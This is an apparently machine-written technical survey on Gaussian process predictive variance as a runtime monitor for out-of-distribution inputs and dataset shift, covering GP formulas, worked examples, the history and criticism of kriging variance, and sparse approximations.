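# Gaussian process predictive variance as a runtime monitor for out-of-distribution inputs and dataset shift

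## Background: Gaussian processes, dataset shift and runtime monitors

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that returns a predicted value for each input and a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is. With the usual settings, the variance grows as an input moves away from the training data, so engineers use that growth as a warning. A program can monitor the variance while a machine runs and raise an alarm when it receives an unfamiliar input. The machine can then slow down, switch to a backup or call a person.

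A learned component is a part of a system, often a neural network, that takes its behaviour from example data instead of hand-written rules. The system needs a warning mechanism because a learned component returns an answer for any input of the right format, even one unlike its training data. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) tests an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and a second turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking force. If the training images all show daylight, the first network still returns a distance at night, and the second network brakes accordingly.

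The true distance is known in a simulator but usually not on the road, where a car with another trustworthy measurement of it would have little need of the network. The network's own confidence is not enough to justify trusting its answer either. Classifiers commonly output a probability for each class, but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that these probabilities are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. Trusting an answer therefore requires other evidence, and one candidate is how closely the input resembles the training inputs.

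### Gaussian processes

In the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes (GPs), Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a GP as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Each variable is the value of an unknown function at one input, so a GP is a probability distribution over functions. For example, the function's values at any five inputs have a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

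Two ingredients fix a GP completely. One is a mean function, which most users set to zero. The other is the kernel, written k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at inputs x and x′. The standard example is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The prior variance v is the variance of the function value at an input before any data arrive. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance an input must move before the function value can change much. The kernel equals v at zero distance. The covariance falls to 0.61v at one length scale and 0.01v at three, where the function values are close to unrelated.

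To predict, one conditions this distribution on data. Suppose there are n training inputs, each with an observed output equal to the function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Rasmussen and Williams offer a picture for the noise-free case: draw functions from the GP at random and throw away every one that disagrees with the observations. The average of the survivors at a new input x∗ is the prediction, and their spread gives the uncertainty. Gaussian algebra delivers the same result without any drawing, and it handles noise as well:

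posterior mean = k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

predictive variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k∗

K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. I is the identity matrix, so s²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The column y holds the n observed outputs, and the column k∗ holds the n kernel values between the new input and each training input. The raised T turns k∗ into a row, and the raised −1 marks a matrix inverse. In the second formula, k(x∗, x∗) is the prior variance at the new input, and the term after the minus sign is how much the data reduce it.

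With a single training point, the matrices reduce to single numbers. Suppose v = 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.1, with one observation, y = 2, at x = 0. For a new input at x = 1, the kernel value is 0.61, the posterior mean is 0.61 × 2 / 1.1, about 1.10, and the predictive variance is 1 − 0.61² / 1.1, about 0.67. If the observed value were 200 instead of 2, the mean would rise to about 110, but the variance would stay at 0.67 because y does not appear in the variance formula. Once the kernel and noise settings are fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the values observed there. This determines much of what a variance-based monitor can and cannot detect.

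The predictive variance also never exceeds the prior variance, because data can only reduce it. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) states this bound. Dividing the predictive variance by the prior variance therefore gives a score between 0 and 1.

The 0.67 in the example is the variance of the function value. A new observation at x = 1 would also include noise, so its variance is 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.77. More observations near x = 1 would push the variance of the function value towards zero, so statisticians class it as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove. The variance of a new observation would never fall below 0.1, however much data were collected. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs should use the noise-free variance, which is what "predictive variance" means here unless the text says otherwise. When the noise variance s² is the same everywhere,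 adding it raises every input's score equally without changing their ranking.

A GP's division of the data into function and noise is itself an estimate. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then refitted the data with the length scale fixed at a wrong value and chose the other settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to the observed outputs. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 because the function was flexible enough to account for nearly all the scatter. With a length scale of 3, the noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated variation in the function as noise. In this example, the marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings over both alternatives.

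A GP can make the predictions itself. In one example in the chapter, a GP predicts the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 joint positions, velocities and accelerations, with about a seventh of the squared error of linear regression. A GP can also be paired with a neural network, which makes the prediction while the GP supplies a variance for the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls a detector built into the model a filter and a separate one a wrapper. A filter needs fewer resources to run, but its performance depends on that of the model it is meant to check.

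### What counts as out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is, loosely, an input unlike those in the training data. Sinha and colleagues found no generally agreed definition in 2022, and *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) still has to choose one of several for its experiments.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is hard to define partly because a single input, such as an image, does not have a distribution. Any input with non-zero probability density under the training distribution could have come from it, so a definition needs a rule for how improbable an input must be to count as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, takes this approach and counts a sample as OOD if its density under the reference distribution is arbitrarily small.

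*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a counterexample to the idea that OOD data must have low density under the training distribution. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. The new points cluster around zero, where the training density peaks, so their average log density under the training distribution is about −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. A region with almost no samples can also have high density. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie in a thin shell around the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre itself.

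Their remedy is to compare the density of normal inputs, p_in, with the density of OOD inputs, p_out. The ratio p_out/p_in is the best possible score, by a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson, but it is not much help for a monitor on its own because nobody knows p_out in advance. A designer must substitute a guess about what will go wrong.

*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) avoids the question of degree by requiring the training density to be exactly zero. But a finite training set consists of isolated points, so someone must still decide how much space around them counts as covered. Tight geometric boundaries exclude nearly all new data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that in high-dimensional spaces such as images, even ordinary test data fall outside the convex hull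 of the training set, the smallest convex region that contains it. They remark that, on a strict reading, only the training data themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

Most research on image classifiers defines OOD inputs by category rather than by density. An input is OOD if its true label is not among the classes the model handles, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this definition as the mainstream one. It is cleaner than a density-based definition, but *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds no consensus on which differences of meaning should count, since categories come at many levels of detail. It also transfers badly to regression, because a network that estimates distances has no list of classes, and an obstacle of a new type still has a distance.

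The same survey also gives a more practical definition of OOD inputs, as those to which the model cannot or should not generalise. Guérin and colleagues show how gradual that boundary can be. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and a neural network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These results show no clear point at which the images become OOD. One could call a set of images OOD when accuracy drops below a chosen limit. That definition is unambiguous, but it applies to a set rather than a single image, and it changes with the network.

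For a deployed system, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can also mean either unfamiliar to the model or outside the conditions its designers planned for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese road sign, which is outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside that domain but may still be unfamiliar to the model. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that loose use of the term may lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

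Predictive variance fits none of these definitions exactly. It does not use class labels or depend on whether a prediction is right. For a GP, the kernel determines how unlike the training data an input is.

### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a change in the data as a whole, whereas OOD usually describes a single input. Cai and colleagues define dataset shift as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in training and in use. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), a shift can change the distribution of inputs, p(x), the distribution of the output given the input, p(y | x), or both.

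Suppose a bakery predicts daily sales from the weather and the day of the week, using last year's records. If its forecasts go wrong this year because weather, weekday and sales are no longer related as they were in those records, that is dataset shift. If the summer is far hotter but customers respond to heat as they did before, p(x) has changed and p(y | x) has not, which is called covariate shift. If the weather is unchanged but a rival opens next door and sales fall on each kind of day, p(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift. A common engineering example of covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and used on a drone at night. For concept shift, Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose propeller actuators slowly wear out, so that the same command no longer produces the same motion.

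In label shift, also called target shift, the distribution of outputs p(y) changes but the distribution of inputs for each output, p(x | y), stays the same. This can happen when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. Authors use these terms differently, especially concept shift, for which some hold p(x) fixed and others hold p(y) fixed.

The variance formula contains inputs but no outputs, so a pure concept shift leaves the predictive variance unchanged. After the rival opened, the bakery's GP would report the same confidence every day while its forecasts became less and less accurate. Label shift is nearly as hard to detect, because the label proportions change but each input may still look familiar. Covariate shift is the natural target, but even then the variance rises only if inputs move to regions where training data are sparse. In Zhang and Wischik's example,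 the new inputs gather in the middle of the training data, so p(x) changes a great deal without triggering a variance alarm. This is arguably correct, since a model should do well in the middle of its data, but it means that the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the distribution is unchanged.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and raises an alarm when a condition for trusting the system fails. The simplest monitors compute a score for each input and trigger a response if the score exceeds a threshold. In a GP-based monitor, the score is the predictive variance or a quantity derived from it. Designers usually set the threshold from the scores of normal data.

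What a system should do after a monitor raises an alarm gets less attention than it deserves. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and found that most studies consider no action beyond the alarm itself. Among those that do, the most common action is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect component. This works when such a controller exists, but a vehicle that depends on cameras often has none. The usual fallbacks are then to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, as is an emergency stop on a motorway. A false alarm that triggers either one can therefore cause harm as well as inconvenience.

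The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm. The missed detection rate is the share of OOD inputs on which it doesn't. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, so neither rate means much alone. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements to specify a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector".

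Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose four normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

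Every such figure depends on what the experimenters chose to count as OOD. As Ferreira and colleagues describe, a common procedure treats the test images of one dataset as normal and a second dataset with different classes as OOD. A high AUROC on that pairing is weak evidence that the monitor will detect fog or a dirty lens. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a monitor that catches 95% of OOD inputs at a false alarm rate of 5% will, in 100,000 inputs, catch 95 of the 100 OOD ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine.

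## 1951 to 2006: how predictive variance rises away from the data

### From gold mines to machine learning

Mining engineers and meteorologists used the variance formula long before anyone applied it to learned components. In the 1940s, engineers at South African gold mines estimated the grade of a block of ore, meaning its gold content, by averaging the nearest core samples, and then mined the blocks with the highest averages. Those blocks tended to be poorer than expected, because the highest averages were partly due to luck in sampling. In 1951 the mining engineer D. G. Krige corrected for this with regression. He gave part of the weight to the samples at the block and the rest to the average of the whole ore body, which pulled extreme estimates back towards that average.

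According to *The Origins of Kriging* (Cressie, 1990), Krige had not yet developed the method now named after him when he wrote his 1951 thesis. In it, he rejected weighting samples by their distance or area of influence and gave equal weight to the samples around a block's edge. By 1962 he was using regression to combine the nearest mined face with the second nearest. In his data, faces several feet apart had a correlation of about 0.8, and faces 200 feet apart had almost none. A year later he and his colleague Ueckermann tried a simpler moving average with weights chosen by judgement. Its predictions nearly matched the regression's, but it offered no way to compute a standard error.

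The French mathematician Georges Matheron solved that problem in a two-volume treatise of 1962 and 1963. He made covariance a single function of location, which gives the covariances among the samples and between the samples and an unsampled point. The best weights and the expected squared error of the prediction, which geostatisticians call the kriging variance, then follow from algebra. The Soviet meteorologist L. S. Gandin published much the same theory in 1963 as "optimum interpolation". Between 1938 and 1949, Wold, Kolmogorov and Wiener had already derived the predictor for time series.

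When the mean is known, Cressie gives the kriging variance as

C(s₀, s₀) − cᵀ C⁻¹ c

The first term is the variance at the unsampled location s₀, and the column c and the matrix C correspond to k∗ and K in the GP formula. The kriging variance is the predictive variance of a GP with the noise set to zero. For any distribution with these covariances, Gaussian or not, it is the smallest expected squared error that a linear predictor can achieve. If the values are jointly Gaussian, it is also the variance of the unknown value given the data.

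Statisticians gradually recognised that the inputs need not be physical locations. *Regression* credits O'Hagan with presenting the general theory in 1978. In 1989 Sacks and colleagues used it to model the output of computer simulations, including a circuit simulation that took six transistor widths as inputs. Williams and Rasmussen introduced it to machine learning in 1996, inspired by a mathematical link between GPs and infinitely large neural networks, and their 2006 textbook explained it to that field. Another textbook chapter, *Gaussian Process Regression*, treats kriging and GP regression as the same subject.

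The mathematics stayed the same when the method moved from geostatistics to machine learning, but distance became harder to define. The distance between two gold samples is measured in metres. Two states of a robot arm differ in joint positions, velocities and accelerations, so someone has to decide how much each difference counts before the distance between them can be calculated.

### The rise, step by step

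The predictive variance is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the data. For example, a model might have two training inputs, 0 and 1, a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale 1, and noise variance s² = 0.01. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, so the matrix K + s²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and 0.61 elsewhere.

At 0.5, halfway between the training inputs, both kernel values are 0.88. Because the layout is symmetrical, the reduction simplifies to 2 × 0.88² / (1.01 + 0.61), about 0.96, which leaves a variance of 0.04. At 2, the kernel values are 0.14 and 0.61, and the reduction is

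[1.01 × (0.14² + 0.61²) − 2 × 0.61 × 0.14 × 0.61] / (1.01² − 0.61²) = 0.45

which leaves 0.55. The same calculation at other inputs gives the following values.

| New input | Kernel value with 0 | Kernel value with 1 | Reduction | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
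| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The reduction shrinks faster than the kernel values because it depends on their squares and products. The kernel value is 0.61 at one length scale from a training input, and its square is 0.37. At two length scales, these fall to 0.14 and 0.02. Most of the rise happens within a few length scales of the data, and beyond that the variance stays at its prior value. Inputs 5 and 500 length scales away get the same score, so the variance can show that an input is far from the data but not how far. The posterior mean also returns to the prior mean, which is usually zero.

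The variance depends on more than the distance to the nearest training input. At 0.5, the observation at 0 or the one at 1 would reduce the variance by 0.77 on its own, but together they reduce it by only 0.96 because their information overlaps. At 2, the observation at 1 alone reduces it by 0.36 and the observation at 0 alone by 0.02, but together they reduce it by 0.45, more than the sum. Two observations also give information about the slope of the function, which helps just beyond the edge of the data.

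The return to the prior variance also assumes a known mean. Geostatisticians usually estimate the mean from the samples, which is called ordinary kriging, and Cressie shows that the uncertainty in this estimate adds a term to the variance. With the two training inputs above, the extra term approaches 0.81 far from the data, so the variance levels off at 1.81 instead of 1. If the model must also estimate a linear trend, the variance keeps growing with distance. A monitor based on such a model gives higher scores to more distant inputs even when they are all far from the data, but its score has no fixed upper limit.

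### What nearby data guarantee

More data cannot raise the predictive variance at any input, provided the kernel and noise settings stay fixed. *Regression* leaves the proof as an exercise and adds that the result does not hold for models in general. To see why it holds for a GP, suppose one more observation arrives at input z. The variance at x∗ falls by

c² / (u + s²)

where c is the covariance between the function values at x∗ and z given the earlier data, and u is the variance at z given the same data. This quantity is never negative. In the example, starting with only the observation at 1, the variance at 2 is 0.64. Adding the observation at 0 lowers it by 0.08, to the 0.55 in the table after rounding.

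This monotonicity leads to a bound on the variance near data. Suppose m training inputs lie within distance r of the new input, and let k(r) be the kernel value at that distance. The average of their m observations has a variance of at most v + s²/m, and its covariance with the function value at the new input is at least k(r). Conditioning on that average alone would leave a variance of at most

v − k(r)² / (v + s²/m)

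and conditioning on all the data cannot leave more. With v = 1, s² = 0.01 and neighbours within a fifth of a length scale, the bound is 0.049 for one neighbour and 0.040 for ten. With a noise variance of 1, it is 0.52 for one neighbour and 0.049 for a hundred. Extra neighbours help mainly by averaging out noise.

The predictive variance is therefore a poor measure of training data density. When noise is low, the variance at an input beside one training example is almost the same as at an input beside a thousand. If OOD inputs are defined by low density, these two cases should score differently. One odd image left in the training set by mistake could keep the variance low for every similar image encountered in use.

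By the same bound, the variance in the worked example cannot exceed 0.55 if any training input lies within 0.89 length scales. An alarm at that level therefore proves that the input is isolated, if one accepts the kernel's measure of distance.

A second bound applies when all n training inputs are at least a distance D away. The reduction is then at most n k(D)² / s², because multiplying a vector by the inverse of K + s²I scales its length by at most 1/s². With 10,000 training inputs, v = 1 and s² = 0.01, the reduction is below 0.01 once D exceeds 4.3 length scales. So even a large training set cannot keep the variance low far from the data. This argument requires a kernel that falls to zero with distance. It does not apply to periodic kernels, for example.

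### A badly chosen length scale

These distances are all measured in length scales, so the length scale determines what counts as far from the data. The next table keeps the same two training inputs and changes only the length scale.

| New input | Variance, length scale 0.3 | Variance, length scale 1 | Variance, length scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
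| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the predictive variance exceeds 0.5. With a length scale of 1, it raises an alarm at an input of 2. With a length scale of 3, it raises no alarm at 3, where the variance is only 0.20, or at 4, where the variance is 0.44. With a length scale of 0.3, it raises an alarm at 0.5, between the two training inputs, and would produce false alarms throughout the region the data were meant to cover.

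Setting the threshold from normal data partly corrects this. With a length scale of 3, the variance at 0.5 is also much lower, about 0.005, so the variance at 3 is still 36 times higher. But a wrong length scale usually distorts the fitted noise as well. Rasmussen and Williams obtained a noise standard deviation of 0.89 from a length scale three times too long. With that noise level, the variance in the present example is 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 3, a ratio of about two, which leaves much less room for a threshold.

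The predictive variance can also be a badly wrong estimate of error. If the function comes from a GP with length scale 1 but the model uses 3, the model's predictive variance at input 3 is 0.20, while the true expected squared error is 2.8. Ignoring the data and predicting zero would give an expected squared error of 1. The model does worse because its long length scale makes it extend the slope between the two observations far beyond the range where that slope is relevant.

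Each input coordinate can have its own length scale. Rasmussen and Williams fitted 21 of them for the robot arm by maximising the marginal likelihood on a subset of the data. This lets the model ignore coordinates that have little effect on the output, but it can also cause a monitor to miss shifts in those coordinates. If one joint's position barely affected the torque in training, its fitted length scale will be long, and the variance will hardly rise when that joint moves to a position absent from the training data, even though the joint might strongly affect the torque there.

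The theory of misspecified kernels offers more reassurance about predictions inside the sampled region than outside it. In 1989 Stein and Handcock studied kriging with a covariance function that is wrong but "compatible" with the true one, a technical condition that depends largely on how the two functions behave at short distances. As observations fill a fixed region more and more densely, predictions made with such a function become almost as accurate as those made with the true one. Stein and Handcock caution that additional sampling of this kind is rare in practice, and that the value of the result depends on whether it applies at realistic sample sizes. A monitor faces a further difficulty, because the inputs that matter most lie outside the region where the observations accumulate.

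Practitioners often check their settings by cross-validation. They remove one observation, predict it from the rest, and repeat for every observation. If the squared errors average about the same as the predicted variances, including noise, the settings are at least consistent with the data. This test could reveal a length scale too long for the sample spacing, but it cannot check the variance several length scales beyond the last sample, because there is no observation there to remove.

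### Where the observed outputs enter

The variance formula does not include the observed outputs. *Regression* describes this as a property of the Gaussian distribution, in which conditioning on some values changes the covariance of the others by the same amount whatever the observed values are, although the shift in their mean depends on those values.

Outputs do enter earlier, when someone fits the kernel. Machine-learning researchers commonly choose the settings that maximise the log marginal likelihood:

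log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

X denotes the training inputs, and the vertical bars around the matrix denote its determinant. The outputs y appear only in the first term, which rewards settings that make the observed values unsurprising. The second term penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost any data.

If the length scale is fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 1% of the prior variance, only the prior variance v is fitted. When the outputs at 0 and 1 are 1 and 1.1, the best value of v is 0.69. When they are 1 and −1, it is 2.48, because such a large difference between neighbouring values suggests a function with larger swings. The predictive variance at 2 is then 0.38 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. The predictive variance at every other input changes by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same, as does the score obtained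 by dividing predictive variance by prior variance. A change in the fitted length scale does alter the ranking.

Geostatisticians traditionally fit a variogram instead. It plots half the average squared difference between two samples' values against the distance between the samples. Samples close together tend to have similar values, and the curve flattens at the distance beyond which samples are nearly unrelated. The sample values determine the shape of the curve, which is used to calculate the covariances for kriging.

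After fitting, new outputs do not change the predictive variance unless someone refits the model, so detecting a pure concept shift requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

### The criticism of kriging variance

Many mining engineers used the kriging variance to judge how far an estimated ore grade might be from the true one. In *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, an email to a geostatistics mailing list, Goovaerts (1998) called this a frequent misuse and named earlier authors who had warned against it. This use assumes that the size of the errors depends only on where the samples lie, not on their values. Goovaerts objected that this assumption rarely holds, because the local variance of the data usually changes across the study area.

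Krige's gold data illustrate the problem. Gold grades are roughly lognormal, so Krige worked with their logarithms, which are roughly Gaussian. Two blocks with the same layout of samples around them have the same kriging variance for the log grade. But if the predicted log grade is higher by 1 in the second block, the variance of its actual grade, which is what matters to the mine, is larger by a factor of e², about 7.4.

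One alternative measures the scatter of the neighbouring samples directly. The interpolation variance is

Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − z∗)²

where z∗ is the kriging estimate, the zᵢ are the sample values behind it and the wᵢ are their kriging weights. Suppose three samples with equal weights have iron contents of 59%, 60% and 61%. The estimate is 60% and the interpolation variance is 0.67. If the samples are 55%, 60% and 65%, the estimate is again 60%, but the interpolation variance is 16.7. The kriging variance is the same in both cases. Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, compared the two measures on data from about 7,000 drillholes at the Capanema iron mine in Brazil. They hold that the kriging variance does not measure the actual dispersion of the data and that the interpolation variance measures it adequately.

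The interpolation variance would be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, however. If the samples of 59%, 60% and 61% were all a hundred length scales away and still had equal weights, the variance would still be 0.67, although agreement among such distant samples is little evidence of the value at an unsampled place. The variance can also be negative, because smooth kernels sometimes give a sample a negative weight, so users have to correct such weights first.

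Another remedy keeps the kriging variance but makes its assumptions more local. An analyst can divide the area into zones and fit a separate variogram in each, so that a zone where values vary little gets a smaller prior variance than one where they vary a lot. Each zone needs enough samples to fit a variogram. Indicator kriging, which Journel introduced in 1983, instead replaces each sample with 1 if its value is below a chosen cutoff and 0 otherwise. Kriging these indicators estimates the probability that the unknown value is below the cutoff. Repeating this for several cutoffs gives a distribution whose spread depends on the neighbouring values.

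Another weakness of the kriging variance is that its calculation assumes the fitted covariance function is known exactly. A Bayesian analysis can instead average over plausible values of the function's parameters. In practice, uncertainty about these parameters often has a large effect on the predictive variance and a smaller effect on the prediction itself, so an engineer could be satisfied with the predictions even though the variance is far off.

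The dispute continued in 2002 with a conference paper titled *Is the ordinary kriging variance a proper measure of interpolation error?* (2002). Despite the earlier warning, Goovaerts listed the variance among kriging's advantages in an encyclopedia entry, *Kriging Interpolation* (2019). The best defence accepts the critics' main point, that the kriging variance summarises the layout of the samples, weighted by how quickly the modelled correlation fades. This summary is still useful because computing it requires no sample values. An engineer can calculate the variance that a proposed set of drillholes would leave before drilling, and move the holes to where they would reduce it most.

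A runtime monitor usually has to score a new input before the true output is available. Predictive variance can provide that score, but it is a limited guide to the size of the error. Two inputs equally far from the training data get the same variance, even if the function is nearly flat around one and changes abruptly around the other. The monitor responds to both in the same way, although the error could be negligible for the first and dangerous for the second.

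## 2005 to 2018: faster approximations, and why some lose the warning

A runtime monitor has to compute its score before the system acts on the input. If a camera delivers ten images a second, a monitor that checks every image has at most a tenth of a second for each. An exact GP with a large training set cannot meet that limit, and some of the faster approximations have a variance that shrinks instead of growing as inputs move away from the training data.

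### What an exact variance costs

Training an exact GP on n examples takes about n³ operations, because it requires inverting or factorising the n-by-n matrix K + s²I. The n weights in (K + s²I)⁻¹y are then fixed, so each posterior mean is a sum of n terms. Each variance takes about n² operations, because the formula has k∗ on both sides of the inverse and k∗ changes with every input. With 10,000 training examples, that is 10,000 operations for a mean and 100 million for a variance. Storing the matrix takes 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry, or 80 gigabytes with 100,000 examples.

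Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen put the practical limit for GP regression at a few thousand training cases in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (2005). Computers have improved since, but the variance remains the bottleneck for a monitor, which trains once but must compute a variance for every input. In *Rapid Uncertainty Computation with Gaussian Processes and Histogram Intersection Kernels* (2012), Freytag, Rodner and colleagues at the University of Jena measured 60 milliseconds per exact variance with 1,500 training images and 1.54 seconds with 10,090. With 50,050 images, the kernel matrix no longer fitted in memory. The designers of an aircraft monitor later replaced a GP with decision trees because the GP required too much computation.

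### Basis functions and inducing points

Most cheap approximations describe the unknown function with a small number m of ingredients. One way is to write it as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

Each weight w has a Gaussian prior, so f is still a GP. Training now only has to infer m weights, which takes about nm² operations. Predicting a mean then takes about m operations, and predicting a variance takes about m². With n = 100,000 and m = 500, a variance takes 250,000 operations instead of 10 billion.

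Another approximation uses m inducing points, which are inputs where the function's values summarise the data. It assumes that training values and new values are related only through the values at these points. The oldest version, the subset of regressors, predicts every other function value from the inducing values and treats that prediction as certain. The function then becomes a weighted sum of m kernel functions centred on the inducing points, so this is a basis-function model too.

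Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen call a GP degenerate if its kernel has only finitely many non-zero eigenvalues, which is true of any model with finitely many basis functions. A model with m basis functions can produce at most m linearly independent functions. Once m noise-free observations have fixed the weights, the model has no uncertainty left at any input, however far from the training data.

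### A variance that falls away from the data

Localised basis functions cause trouble even with very little data. *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) analysed the relevance vector machine, a popular model that Tipping introduced in 2001. The model usually starts with a bump-shaped basis function on every training input, then learns which ones to keep. Those it keeps are called "relevance vectors".

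Suppose a model has a single basis function, φ(x) = exp(−x²/2), whose weight has prior variance 1, and one observation at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1. The observation reduces the variance of the weight to 1/(1 + 1/0.1), about 0.091, so the predictive variance at x is 0.091 φ(x)². The table compares this variance with that of an exact GP with the same data, prior variance 1 and length scale 1.

| New input | Basis function | Variance, one basis function | Variance, exact GP |
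|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.033 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.0017 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The two models' variances agree at the training input and then move in opposite directions as the distance from it increases. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 on the one-function model would raise an alarm only for inputs within 0.77 of the training input.

The prior causes the problem. At x = 3, the model's prior variance is φ(3)², about 0.0001, so even without data the model gives almost no probability to function values far from zero. Dividing the predictive variance by the prior variance doesn't help, because in this example the ratio is 0.091 everywhere. Wider basis functions don't guarantee a rise in variance either. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried functions that grow without limit as distance increases, and the uncertainty still failed to grow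 properly away from the data.

An engineer who tests only prediction accuracy could easily miss this, because the subset of regressors and one of the repaired methods below have identical posterior means and differ only in their variance.

### Restoring the missing variance

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela fix this with augmentation, which adds a basis function centred on the new input at prediction time. The prior variance of its weight is set to the variance of the observed outputs. They warn against fitting this prior variance by marginal likelihood, because a basis function far from all the data doesn't help explain the data, so the fit would usually remove it. In the example, augmentation with a weight variance of 1 raises the predictive variance at x = 3 from 0.00001 to about 1.

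Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tested this repair, called augmentation, on Boston house prices and a simulated robot arm, using the average negative log density of the test outputs (lower is better). On house prices, augmentation improved the score from 0.469 to 0.408, compared with 0.219 for a full GP. On the robot arm, it improved the score from −1.22 to −1.33, compared with −1.74 for the full GP. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so these scores mostly reflect familiar inputs and give little evidence of how well either model would flag unfamiliar ones. Augmentation also loses much of the computational saving, because each prediction needs the whole training set and about nm operations. They offered it mainly to demonstrate the cause of the failure.

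A cheaper repair puts back the variance that the subset of regressors discards. Let q(x∗, x∗) be the prior variance of the degenerate model at the new input. The repaired variance is

k(x∗, x∗) − q(x∗, x∗) + variance of the degenerate model

Far from the inducing points, q and the last term both go to zero, leaving the full prior variance. With one inducing point at 0, the example's variance at x = 1 is 1 − 0.37 + 0.03, about 0.67, the same as the exact GP's. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen show that three methods make this correction with the same order of computation as the subset of regressors. They differ in how they treat the training values. The deterministic training conditional (DTC) treats them as fully determined by the inducing values. The fully independent version (FITC) treats the variance that the inducing points don't explain at each training input as extra independent noise,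 and the partially independent version (PITC) keeps some correlations within blocks of training data.

These methods measure familiarity by distance from the inducing points, which may not cover all the data. Suppose the example has a second training input at 3 but still only one inducing point, at 0. The exact variance at 3 is about 0.09, but DTC gives 1.00, so a monitor would raise a false alarm at a training input. False alarms are preferable to the original fault, a variance that vanishes far from the data, because an engineer can find them by running the monitor on normal data. Finding the detections missed because of a vanishing variance requires inputs the engineer may not have.

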